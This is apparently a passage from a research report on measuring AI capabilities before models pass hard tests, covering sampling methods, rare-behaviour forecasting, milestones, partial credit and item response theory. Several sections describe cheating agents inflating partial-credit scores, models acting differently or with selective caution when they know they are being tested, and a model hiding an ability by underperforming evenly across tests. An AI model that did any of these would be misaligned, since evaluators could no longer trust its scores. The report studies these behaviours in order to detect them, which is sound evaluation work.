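A developer who gives each model 50 runs and marks them pass or fail has a 94% chance of recording no passes for the model with 80% reliability, and an 11% chance for the model with 90%. The two models' average step counts differ by about 3.5 standard errors, because failed runs count towards the average too. If each row were a new generation of models, the step count would show clear growth at the second generation, when perhaps two of the 50 runs would pass.

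For a task of unlimited length, the average number of steps completed would be p/(1 − p), the odds of success at a single step. Those odds are 4, 9, 19 and 99 for the four models. Counting steps therefore measures reliability fairly directly, until the model gets close to the end of the task and the count hits a ceiling.

In real tasks, agents often notice and repair their mistakes, so a failed step need not end the run. Steps also differ in difficulty. If a model could never do the twentieth step, the average number of steps it completed could rise to 19 while its chance of finishing the task stayed at zero.

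### Sampling until a success appears

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, objected to changing the metric because evaluators want to know how often a model completes the task, which a count of wrong tokens does not measure. They kept pass-or-fail marking and greatly increased the number of attempts. Their method, PassUntil, has the model attempt an item repeatedly until it has succeeded r times, where r is usually one or two. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They stopped at about 100,000 attempts if successes were too rare.

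Small models had more ability than their scores suggested. Hu and colleagues tested four small public models on two BIG-Bench tasks that were very hard for them. Given 10,000 attempts at each item, the models got most items right at least once. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure ability, cites a similar result for AlphaCode, a program-writing system, which rose from nearly 0% on the first attempt to over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million.

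With such small rates to work from, Hu and colleagues could look for a trend. Researchers had already found that a model's loss per token falls as a power of its size N. If the losses on all the tokens of an answer shrink at the same rate, the success rate should follow

success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

where c and α are constants for the task. The negative logarithm of the success rate then shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in size. Suppose the factor is one half and a small model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. Models 10, 100 and 1,000 times larger would succeed 0.3%, 5.6% and 24% of the time. On a test of 50 such items with one attempt each, the expected scores of the four models would be about 0, 0, 3 and 12.

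Hu and colleagues trained two series of models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, fitted this curve to each item, and predicted the results of a model with 2.4 billion. On HumanEval, a programming test, they predicted a success rate of 5.987% and the model achieved 5.990%. They quote this error, 0.05% of the true value, in their abstract, but their other three predictions were off by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19%. The predicted model was only 1.6 times the size of the biggest one they had fitted, so the results do not show that the method works over a tenfold or hundredfold increase. The predictions are still impressive because two of the four rates were below 0.4%, where a short test would most likely have given a score of zero.

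The method costs more as the success rate falls, because an item with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 needs about 1,000 attempts for each success. That is cheap when each attempt is a line of text, but expensive when each is an hour of work by an agent. At $2 per run, 100,000 attempts at a single item cost $200,000, and if the success rate were one in a million, there would still be about a 90% chance of seeing no successes. The method also needs an automatic way to check each answer and a task that nobody can pass by guessing, which excludes multiple-choice questions.

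Stopping at the first success saves money but biases the estimate upward, because the success sometimes comes early by luck and 1/K is then far too high. For a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the average value of 1/K is nearly 7 in 1,000. Waiting for a second success and using 1/(K − 1), where K now counts all attempts up to that second success, removes the bias. The bias matters less for a trend, since it affects all weak models in roughly the same way, but it would matter a good deal to a developer who wanted the rate itself.

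Hu and colleagues tried eight tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On three of them, the smallest models had no success in 100,000 attempts. On the other five, success grew faster than the formula allows, which they call accelerated emergence. They proved that a long chain of steps that each follow the formula cannot explain this, because the hardest step comes to limit the chain, and its success grows more slowly than the formula predicts. They suggest that a model may contain several internal mechanisms for the same task, with a better one taking over as the model grows, though they describe their test of this idea as superficial. If a dangerous capability grew this way, a developer who fitted the formula to small models would expect it later than it came.

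### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

A developer might test a chatbot on a thousand harmful requests, get no harmful answers, and then release it to users who send far more. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate how the model will respond across that larger number of requests. For each query they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model gives the unwanted answer to that query. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but they differ enormously between queries, and much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

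Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and look only at the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, suggests that near the top the share of queries scoring at least ψ falls exponentially. If only one query in n scores that high, then

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

This is a straight line with constants a and b, where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten points and extend it to a larger n. They then convert the score back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

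Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the top one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The negative logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third for a tenfold increase in the number of queries. If it keeps doing so, the worst of 10,000 queries will get a harmful answer about 0.2% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7% of the time. PassUntil shows the same pattern, with model size in place of the number of queries.

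To test the method, researchers had a version of Claude that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 requests were used to predict 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are worse than overestimates here because they falsely reassure developers.

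The forecasts took little compute because Jones and colleagues mostly avoided sampling. They chose one harmful sentence per substance and calculated the model's probability of writing exactly that sentence, or a key word in it. But a model can give dangerous advice in many ways, so this is only a proxy for the chance of a useful answer. The method also assumes that real users send the same mix of requests as the testers, and that attackers do not learn from their failures. It forecasts the behaviour of one finished model under heavier use, so a developer could not use it to predict the abilities of the next model.

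### Milestones and expert help

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) proposed two ways to estimate the chance that an agent completes a task it has never been seen to complete. Their tasks concerned self-proliferation, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure or acquiring resources. In the milestone method, evaluators divide the task into stages that the agent must pass in a fixed order. They then start the agent at the beginning of each stage, as if it had finished everything before, usually from a solution written by a person. The estimate for the whole task is the product of the rates:

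P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of passing the second milestone for an agent that has passed the first. If an agent has a 10% chance at each of four milestones, its chance of completing the task is 1 in 10,000. Evaluators who ran only the whole task would need about 10,000 runs to see one success. With ten runs at each milestone, 40 in total, they could expect a success at every stage. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) proved that splitting a task up this way does not make the estimate noisier and almost always makes it more precise.

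Milestones make even a complete failure more informative. Two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at every stage of a task with four milestones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reports that Phuong and colleagues used these results to calculate an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would have given a bound of about 1 in 12 by the same kind of calculation.

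Most of the difference comes from three assumptions in the calculation: that the agent has to pass all four milestones, that its chances of passing each are independent, and that the prepared starting points resemble the situations it would get itself into. When Højmark and colleagues compared milestone estimates with actual success rates, the estimates tended to be too low.

The bound also applies to a single attempt, whereas an agent in the world can usually try again. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues worked out what the same 40 failures imply about repeated attempts, which depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Let p be its chance of passing each of k milestones, and B the number of tries it can make, each at one milestone. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, its chance of finishing is roughly B × p^k when p is small. If it keeps each milestone it passes,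 the chance is roughly (Bp)^k / k!, which grows much faster with B.

With four milestones, doubling the attempts doubles the risk for an agent that loses everything and multiplies it by about 16 for an agent that keeps its progress. The 40 failures are enough to show, with 97.5% confidence, that the risk stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts if the agent loses everything (185 with a computer-assisted proof), but for only 10 if it keeps its progress. A developer who reports the bound without saying which case applies leaves out a large part of the risk.

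Phuong and colleagues' other method is for agents that cannot complete even the separate stages. At each step the agent proposes several actions, and the evaluators rank them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert then picks the first action on the list that would help. Picking number i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help. The estimated chance that the agent would have succeeded alone is the product of 1/(i(i + 1)) over all the steps. For example, an expert who picks numbers 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2 has given about 9.2 bits of help, which corresponds to an estimated success rate of 1 in 576.

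The values of 1/(i(i + 1)) for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to 1, so the formula is in effect a guess about how often the helpful action would be in each position. The guess is pessimistic for a capable agent, because even the model's own first choice counts as one bit, or a 50% chance. An agent that needed no correction in 30 steps would get an estimated success rate of about one in a billion, which helps to explain why Højmark and colleagues found that this method underestimated success even more than milestones did. The bits might still help a developer compare successive models, because the amount of help needed could fall while unaided successes stayed at zero.

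### Credit for unfinished work

A simpler approach is to mark unfinished work directly, without turning the marks into a probability. In Cybench, Zhang and colleagues broke each hacking challenge into a series of questions. One challenge involves a website whose login uses one-time passwords. The questions ask which file reveals the account details, which file contains the flaw in the password check, which operator causes the flaw, what type of value gets past the check, and finally what the secret string is. GPT-4o got the second question wrong and the other four right.

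Zhang and colleagues compute three scores from such results. The unguided score is pass or fail on the whole challenge without the questions. The subtask score is the share of questions answered correctly, here four fifths. The subtask-guided score is pass or fail on the last question alone, here a pass. The questions are also hints. The third names the file that GPT-4o failed to identify in the second, so GPT-4o's success on the last question does not show that it could have found the flaw by itself. The subtask-guided score measures what a model can do with some direction, which may well be the right measure if the worry is a moderately skilled person using the model.

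Evaluators can avoid giving hints by examining what an agent did on its own. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), which also uses hacking challenges, turns a published solution to each challenge into a list of checkpoints, such as recovering a password or getting a first foothold on the target machine. An automatic evaluator then reads the record of a run and marks the checkpoints the agent reached. This works because each challenge has only one route to the solution. If a task has several, an agent that takes an unlisted route could get a low score for good work.

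*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that use ordinary computer programs, handles this by ignoring the order. It has about 27 checkpoints per task on average, and its graders compare all of them with the final state of the computer. They use a language model as judge for only about 12% of the total score. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) has 46 long tasks in areas from software to climate science, and a fixed program grades them. Each subtask k gets a mark r_k between 0 and 1 and a weight w_k, and the score is the weighted average:

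R = Σ w_k r_k / Σ w_k

Subtasks are weighted equally unless the designers want the final goal to count for more. This choice is subjective, and different weights could make the same progress look early or late. With equal weights, an agent that finished 20 easy subtasks out of 25 would score 80%, even if nearly all the difficulty lay in the other five. *WindowsWorld* (2026) therefore reports the share of intermediate checks passed separately from final success. People confirmed that each check was essential to the task, which reduces the risk of rewarding unnecessary steps. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) recommends repeated checks during a run to show whether the agent is still advancing, has stalled, or has lost ground.

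Some tasks have a natural continuous score, such as how accurate a trained model is. METR's RE-Bench, which compares agents with human experts on AI research, uses tasks of this kind. The raw scores come in different units, so designers have to choose a common scale. *RSI-Forge* (2026), a collection of research tasks made from published papers, uses

b = (v − w) / (u − w)

where v is the agent's result, w is the result of the solution it starts with, and u is the target. An agent that improves nothing gets 0 and one that reaches the target gets 1. If a judge finds that the agent broke the rules of the task, however, it also gets 0. This is sensible for training, but anyone tracking danger would want to keep those zeros apart from the zeros of agents that could not do the work.

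*AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tests agents on designing learning algorithms, and most submissions to most tasks fail to beat the standard solution. Pass-or-fail marking would treat a near miss like a complete failure, so the benchmark uses a scale that runs from the result of a model with no information about the task to the best value the metric can take. This scale also separates the weak submissions from one another, and an early warning would have to come from differences among them.

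METR considers continuous scoring much more statistically efficient than recording whether an agent beat a human reference score. To translate a continuous score into human terms, however, evaluators need to know people's results throughout the period of work, not just at one point. The score also depends on how long the agent runs. According to METR, agents' results level off earlier than people's on most current tasks, so an agent may look better than an expert after an hour and worse after a day. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) addresses the timing by recording an agent's best result so far at up to 20 points in a run and giving equal weight to the early, middle and late stages. Two agents with the same final result then get different scores if one reached it sooner.

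Partial credit can also rise without any growth in ability. For 15 of 18 tasks in *PartHackBench*, Yang, Xie and Xiong (2026) constructed pairs of runs in which an honest agent and a cheating one ended with the same real progress. Under a scoring rule that gave credit for every milestone an agent had ever reached, the cheating runs scored 0.25 higher on average. The rule also missed all 14 cases in which the agent had reached a milestone and then undone it. Scoring the final state of the computer, as *OSWorld 2.0* does, would catch such reversals. But an honest agent that got most of the way through a task and then broke its own work would receive no credit, although it may be much closer to success than one that never got started.

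## The view that models and tasks belong on one statistical scale

Partial credit gets more information out of a hard task that models mostly fail. Other researchers use easier tasks, which the same models sometimes pass. If they know how much harder the dangerous task is, they can estimate a model's chance of completing it before anyone has seen a model succeed. They usually do this with item response theory (IRT). Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that IRT comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who took different exams. IRT is useful for AI models because developers rarely run all of them on the same benchmarks.

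### From passes and failures to a scale

An IRT analysis starts from a table with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a pass or a failure in each cell. The analyst picks a formula for the chance of a pass, and a computer searches for the abilities θ and difficulties b under which the observed table is most probable. The simplest formula, the Rasch model, is the logistic curve from the first section:

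P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The log-odds that a model with ability θ succeeds on an item with difficulty b are θ − b. For any model, the log-odds on two items with difficulties b₁ and b₂ therefore differ by b₂ − b₁, because θ cancels out. This means analysts can compare items using any suitable group of models, and models using any suitable group of items. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) relies on this property, which statisticians call specific objectivity.

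The Rasch model assumes that success rises equally sharply with ability on every item. The two-parameter model gives each item its own slope a, also known as its discrimination:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Epoch AI, which publishes a capability index built on this formula, compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on its scale. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model's capability has to rise by about 35 points for its score to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but by only about 13 points on ARC-AGI.

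The slope also enters the formula for the information that an item gives about a model's ability:

I = a²P(1 − P)

Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the estimated ability is 1/√I, where I is the total information. Steep items measure ability more precisely, but over a narrower range. For a model at 145.4, a single item with ARC-AGI's slope would provide nearly seven times as much information as one with WeirdML's. For a model at 120, it would provide only a third as much.

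For multiple-choice items, statisticians can add a guessing term c, the chance that a model with no relevant ability gets the item right:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Guessing removes the largest share of information from items that are far too hard for a model, which carry little information to begin with. If the discrimination parameter a is 1 and the guessing parameter c is 0.25, an item four units above the model's ability carries about a twentieth of the information it would carry without guessing.

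Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) handles guessing more simply for one of its measures. It subtracts the guessing rate from the raw score and divides the result by the difference between the highest attainable score and the guessing rate. A raw score of 40% on a four-option test becomes 20% if the highest attainable score is 100%. Scores below the guessing rate become zero.

Researchers disagree about whether to include the slope. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that slopes varied about tenfold within each of eight safety benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected equal slopes on all eight. Adding a guessing term improved the fit on only one benchmark, and only by one of two standard criteria. Wang and colleagues use the Rasch model, which assumes equal slopes, because letting slopes differ makes comparisons depend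 more on the particular items and models used. The choice matters most for a model whose ability is far below the difficulty of the items of interest.

### Two zeros on a hard test

Suppose a hard test and an easy test each have 50 items, and the items within each test are equally hard. Models A and B both score zero on the hard test. A stronger reference model gets some items right and some wrong on both tests.

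| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Odds on an easy item | Chance on a hard item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 9 to 1 | 1 in 10 (observed) |
| A | 10 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1 to 4 | 1 in 325 (predicted) |
| B | 30 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 3 to 2 | 1 in 55 (predicted) |

The reference model's odds of success are 9 to 1 on an easy item and 1 to 9 on a hard one, so its odds are 81 times lower on the hard items. Under the Rasch model, the same factor applies to every other model. A's odds fall from 1 in 4 to 1 in 324, and B's fall from 3 in 2 to 1 in 54, which gives the chances in the last column. The hard items are 4.4 units more difficult in log-odds. If the threshold is a 50% success rate on the hard items, B is 4.0 units short and A is 5.8 units short. If each new generation gained one unit, as in the first section's example, B would be four generations from the threshold and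 A about six.

With these chances, there is a 34% probability that both models fail all 50 hard items.

But the prediction for B is rough. Sampling error in the reference model's two scores makes the 4.4 uncertain by about 0.67 units, and B's own score on the easy test adds a little more uncertainty. The 95% range for B's chance on a hard item runs from about 0.4% to 7%. Using four such reference models instead of one would halve the error in the 4.4.

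A bigger problem is that researchers cannot separate the hard items' slope from their difficulty using a single reference model. If the hard items' slope were half that of the easy items, the reference model's scores would be the same, but A's predicted chance would be 1 in 55 and B's about 1 in 23. To estimate the slope, researchers need at least two models of different ability that sometimes pass the hard items, and they do not have these when a danger test is new and almost every model fails it.

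### Benchmarks joined end to end

The reference model linked the two tests because it was scored on both. Test designers can also link tests by including the same items, known as anchor items, in each. Either method can combine short scales into a long one. Models rise from the floor of a benchmark to its ceiling, and they start to score on a harder benchmark before they reach that ceiling.

A test whose items vary in difficulty can measure a much wider range of ability than a test of the same length whose items are equally hard. With the first section's limit of one unit on the standard error, 50 equally hard Rasch items can measure models over about 8 units of ability. Fifty items with difficulties spread evenly over 20 units can measure models over about 21 units. The spread makes the test less precise in the middle of the range, where the standard error rises from 0.28 to 0.63.

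Every join adds error, though. If each is uncertain by 0.67 units, a chain of four independent joins is uncertain by about 1.3 units, or a factor of nearly four in the odds. Testing the same models on several benchmarks keeps the chain from depending on any one join.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) joined 38 public benchmarks in this way in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, because a single benchmark can be too hard or too easy to distinguish between models. The early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Neither benchmark could be used on its own to track progress from GPT to o3.

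Their formula is the two-parameter model with whole benchmarks in place of items:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which is lower if its tasks vary more in difficulty. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models, covering about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to link the benchmarks to one another. Cybench, the hacking test, is one of the 38 benchmarks. The formula doesn't include dates or computing power, so its assumptions would not produce a steady trend over time.

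Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). If that continued, the best model of October 2028 would score about 4.4. To make the scores easier to interpret, they compared them with METR's time horizons, which measure ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Capability scores correlated closely with the logarithm of the time horizon (R² of 0.85).

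The scale is least reliable for the hardest benchmarks. Few models do well on them, so most of the data comes from the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. If so, forecasts based on those difficulties would put the date when models master a benchmark too late. The floor effect therefore remains at the top of the joined scale, where a warning of new dangerous capabilities would have to appear.

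Epoch AI's public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also replaces single best-fitting values with a Bayesian analysis, which gives each model a range of plausible scores. With data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI reports these scores for some of the models that held the record when they came out:

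| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The record has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Extending the trend gives about 169 for a record-setting model released in early December 2026, with a 90% interval of 165 to 175. Claude Fable 5's interval is 6.4 points wide, more than five months of progress at that rate, so the index is much better for showing a trend over several models than for placing one model precisely.

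### Detecting an acceleration

If progress speeds up, a developer whose plans assume a steady pace will have less time to prepare before a model reaches a threshold. Scores on a single benchmark are a poor guide to pace, as the example in the first section showed, so Ho and colleagues tested whether their scale could detect a change in pace. They fitted two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to the scores of the best models and counted an acceleration if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio.

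Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated models and benchmarks. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months if all models sped up. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. When they simulated steady progress, the method wrongly detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. They recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

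In the real data, the breakpoint fell in April 2024. Progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a ratio of 1.95, just below the method's threshold of 2. The method was published more than a year after the change, so this retrospective result does not show that it would have detected the change within two or three months, using the benchmarks and models available then.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses a longer series, starting in December 2021, and finds a 90% acceleration at the same date. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that progress went from about 8 points a year to 15, but urges caution about scores from before 2023. The September 2026 analysis, which has no data from before 2023, fits separate lines to reasoning models and other models, and gets 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. These analyses all find that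 progress sped up in 2024, but the size of the change depends on the data and how the analyst divides it.

Epoch AI's April 2026 report used four measures instead of one and compared eight possible growth curves by how well each predicted later results. The ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks all showed strong evidence of acceleration, but a WeirdML index did not. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit code and no outside tools, and the series had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the data may have been too thin to show a change. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have concentrated their training, so abilities that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

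### From general ability to hacking

A general index measures danger only indirectly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* therefore combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model turns a software flaw into a working attack. It concluded that Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance in that skill. This is a good use of combined benchmarks, because Mythos Preview and its predecessor both got full marks on Cybench.

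The ECI has no maximum, but an index depends on benchmarks that models have not mastered. Epoch AI computes an index for a field only if a model has scored between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field. If models got full marks on every hacking benchmark, Epoch AI would have no basis for a new score until someone made a harder test.

Epoch AI also publishes indices for mathematics and software engineering, which it scales to match its general index. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect of a model with a general score of 160. Because of this scaling, the indices can show which models are unusually good at mathematics, but not whether mathematical ability has grown faster than general ability.

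Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, which combines internal and external benchmarks. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the company introduced it in its safety evaluations of Mythos Preview. Such an index suits a developer whose individual tests keep reaching their ceilings, because the index can draw on whichever tests still separate recent models. But the choice of benchmarks affects the result. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's because it contains more programming and agent tasks, while mathematics drives more of the progress at the top of Epoch AI's.

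The results also depend on which models are included. In November 2026, METR used Anthropic's index to assess whether AI research at the company was speeding up. Globaia reports that METR's figure was higher than the one in Anthropic's system card, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. An outsider with data only on released models would have seen the change later.

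### Tests that adapt to the model

Adaptive testing uses a model's results so far to choose each new item. It aims for items the model passes about half the time, since these give the most information about its ability. The evaluator starts with a rough estimate of that ability, gives the model the most informative item at that level and updates the estimate. A pass leads to a harder item and a failure to an easier one, and the process repeats until the error in the estimate is small enough.

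Ten Rasch items that a model passes half the time carry 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 units of information, the same amount that the 50 items spread over 20 units of ability carry for a model in the middle of the range. Choosing items at the model's level could therefore remove 40 of the 50 items. The reduction is somewhat smaller in real tests, because the evaluator needs the first few items to find the right level. It would be especially useful for agent tasks that take hours to run.

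Adaptive testing needs a bank of items with known difficulties, and a strong enough model will pass all of them. Wang and colleagues address this with Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which makes new items when the bank runs out. They built separate scales for four behaviours:

- refusing harmful requests
- answering harmless requests that look harmful
- following instructions with constraints, such as a length limit
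- resisting pressure from a user to change a correct answer

For each behaviour, nine reference models attempted every candidate item 40 times. Wang and colleagues kept an item if at least one of the nine passed it between 20% and 80% of the time, and used the Rasch model to estimate the difficulty of each item they kept. They hold these difficulties fixed, so testing a new model changes only the estimate of that model's ability.

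If the new model falls outside the range of the nine, a search program writes items for it. The program takes a plain request and adds up to three complications, such as a role-play setting, a length limit or a persuasive objection. It tries the result on the new model several times and gives it a reward of

r = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

where p is the share of attempts that the model passed. The reward is 1 at a pass rate of 50% and 0 if the model always passes or always fails. The program increasingly favours requests and complications that have earned high rewards, adds more complications when items are too easy, and uses fewer when they are too hard. There are 875 plain harmful requests and 397 complications to combine with them, so it is unlikely to exhaust the possibilities.

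The nine reference models then have to attempt the new items so that the items can be placed on the old scale. This works if the new model is only slightly outside their range. If it is four units above the best of the nine, that reference model will pass only 1.8% of its attempts at an item the new model passes half the time, and has a 48% chance of failing all 40 attempts. The search would have found a suitable item, but a floor effect in the reference models would make its difficulty hard to estimate. Adding stronger models to the reference group as they appear would solve much of this problem.

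Complicating a short request automatically is also much easier than writing a new hacking task that would take an expert a week to complete. The method seems best suited to behaviours that an evaluator can test in a few messages.

### Item response theory on safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied the two-parameter model to the results of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They removed items that had no valid results or on which all models scored the same, which left 5,067. Here a "correct" answer is a safe one, such as refusing to help with a crime, and "ability" is the tendency to give such answers.

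They found that about ten adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate a model's full score on several individual benchmarks, which cuts the cost of testing by 97% to 99%. They checked this on models they had not used to estimate the items' properties. Three fixed tests of 25 items each, under 2% of the whole collection, recovered the three broad tendencies they had found in the data.

Short tests save work on each new model only after the initial calibration, which took about a million responses. They also do not extend the range of the original benchmarks, so a shortened version of a saturated benchmark is still saturated.

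An IRT analysis can also detect some models that behave differently because they are being tested. It gives a probability for each pattern of answers, so a model that fails easy items and passes hard ones stands out even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and had them act with maximum caution. In some runs, the models did this only for one kind of request or after a trigger phrase. The method caught at least 80% of these selective changes, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models.

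A model that changed its behaviour evenly across all items would look like an ordinary model with a different level of ability. To detect the change, an evaluator needs an earlier estimate of the same model's ability, which does not exist for a new model. This is a serious gap in tests for dangerous capabilities, where a model might hide an ability by doing somewhat worse on everything.

### When the data cannot place a model

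Zero scores are still partly a problem in IRT. If a model fails every item, the probability of that result is the product of all the terms 1 − P. Lowering θ always increases this product, so the ability that best fits the result is minus infinity. For a model that passes every item, the estimate is plus infinity. An item's estimated difficulty is also infinite if every model gets the same result on it, plus infinity if they all fail and minus infinity if they all pass.

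The standard reply is to add a prior, a statement of which abilities are plausible before any results come in. If a model fails 50 Rasch items of difficulty 0, and the prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the model's most probable ability is −2.8, which corresponds to a 5.6% chance of success on each item. With a standard deviation of 3, it is −4.6, or a 1% chance. Both estimates are reasonable, but they differ only because the priors do. A prior makes it possible to calculate an estimate, but the missing information can only come from testing the model on easier items.

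Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, and it treats a score of 0% as 0.1% and 100% as 99.9%. These rules keep a row of zeros from dominating a model's estimate, but the first also excludes models too weak for most of the tests.

Priors are more clearly useful for estimating items. Without them, an item that perfectly divides the tested models gets an infinite slope, which often happens by luck when there are few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 steepest items in one half, and measured their slopes again in the other. The items kept 28% of their apparent slope on one benchmark and 38% on another without priors, compared with 68% and 76% with them. An adaptive test built without priors would favour items that only looked informative.

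The scale's unit and zero point are also arbitrary. Predicted scores stay the same if an analyst doubles all abilities and difficulties and halves all slopes, or adds a constant to all abilities and difficulties. Analysts therefore fix two points, as Epoch AI does with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, or hold the difficulties of some anchor items constant when they add new items. This makes scores comparable over time, but a unit still has no meaning outside the scale, which is why some critics dismiss such units altogether.

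### More than one ability

The ECI's formula assumes that a single number sums up a model. This works fairly well for general benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounted for 71% of the variation in scores on average. But the errors are systematic. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general score predicts on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software tasks, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. They cite an analysis that needed two numbers to explain most of the differences between models. The second number was high for models good at programming but weaker at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

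A single number is a poor summary of how models perform on the safety benchmarks. It explained 47% of the differences between models, while three numbers explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues interpret the three as refusal strictness, truthfulness and caution about harm that depends on context. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a single safety score would count the tendency to refuse as a merit on some benchmarks and a fault on another.

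Statisticians can replace the single ability with several. With two, the formula becomes

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

where a₁ and a₂ state how much the item depends on each ability, and d sets its overall difficulty. High ability of one kind can then make up for low ability of the other. The extra numbers require more data, and they have to come from items that depend on the two abilities to different degrees. If hacking depended heavily on an ability that few of the available benchmarks measure, a general index could rise slowly while the danger grew quickly.

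Even several numbers may not be enough if individual items do not follow a smooth curve. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave items from six benchmarks to six models, ranked by overall performance, 20 times each. They flagged an item if stronger models did worse on it than weaker ones by more than chance would easily explain. This rule should flag no more than about 5% of items by chance. They flagged 4% to 8% of items on MATH, a set of competition problems, depending on the group of models, and 48% to 58% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

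Some of the flagged items had faulty questions or answer keys, and evaluators could remove those items. Others may depend on knowledge that a weaker model happens to have. Averages over hundreds of items can still rise smoothly with ability, which would explain why benchmark-level indices work better than one would expect from these figures. Such irregularities affect the average much more in a test of dangerous capability with only a few dozen tasks.

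## The view that difficulty should be measured in human working time

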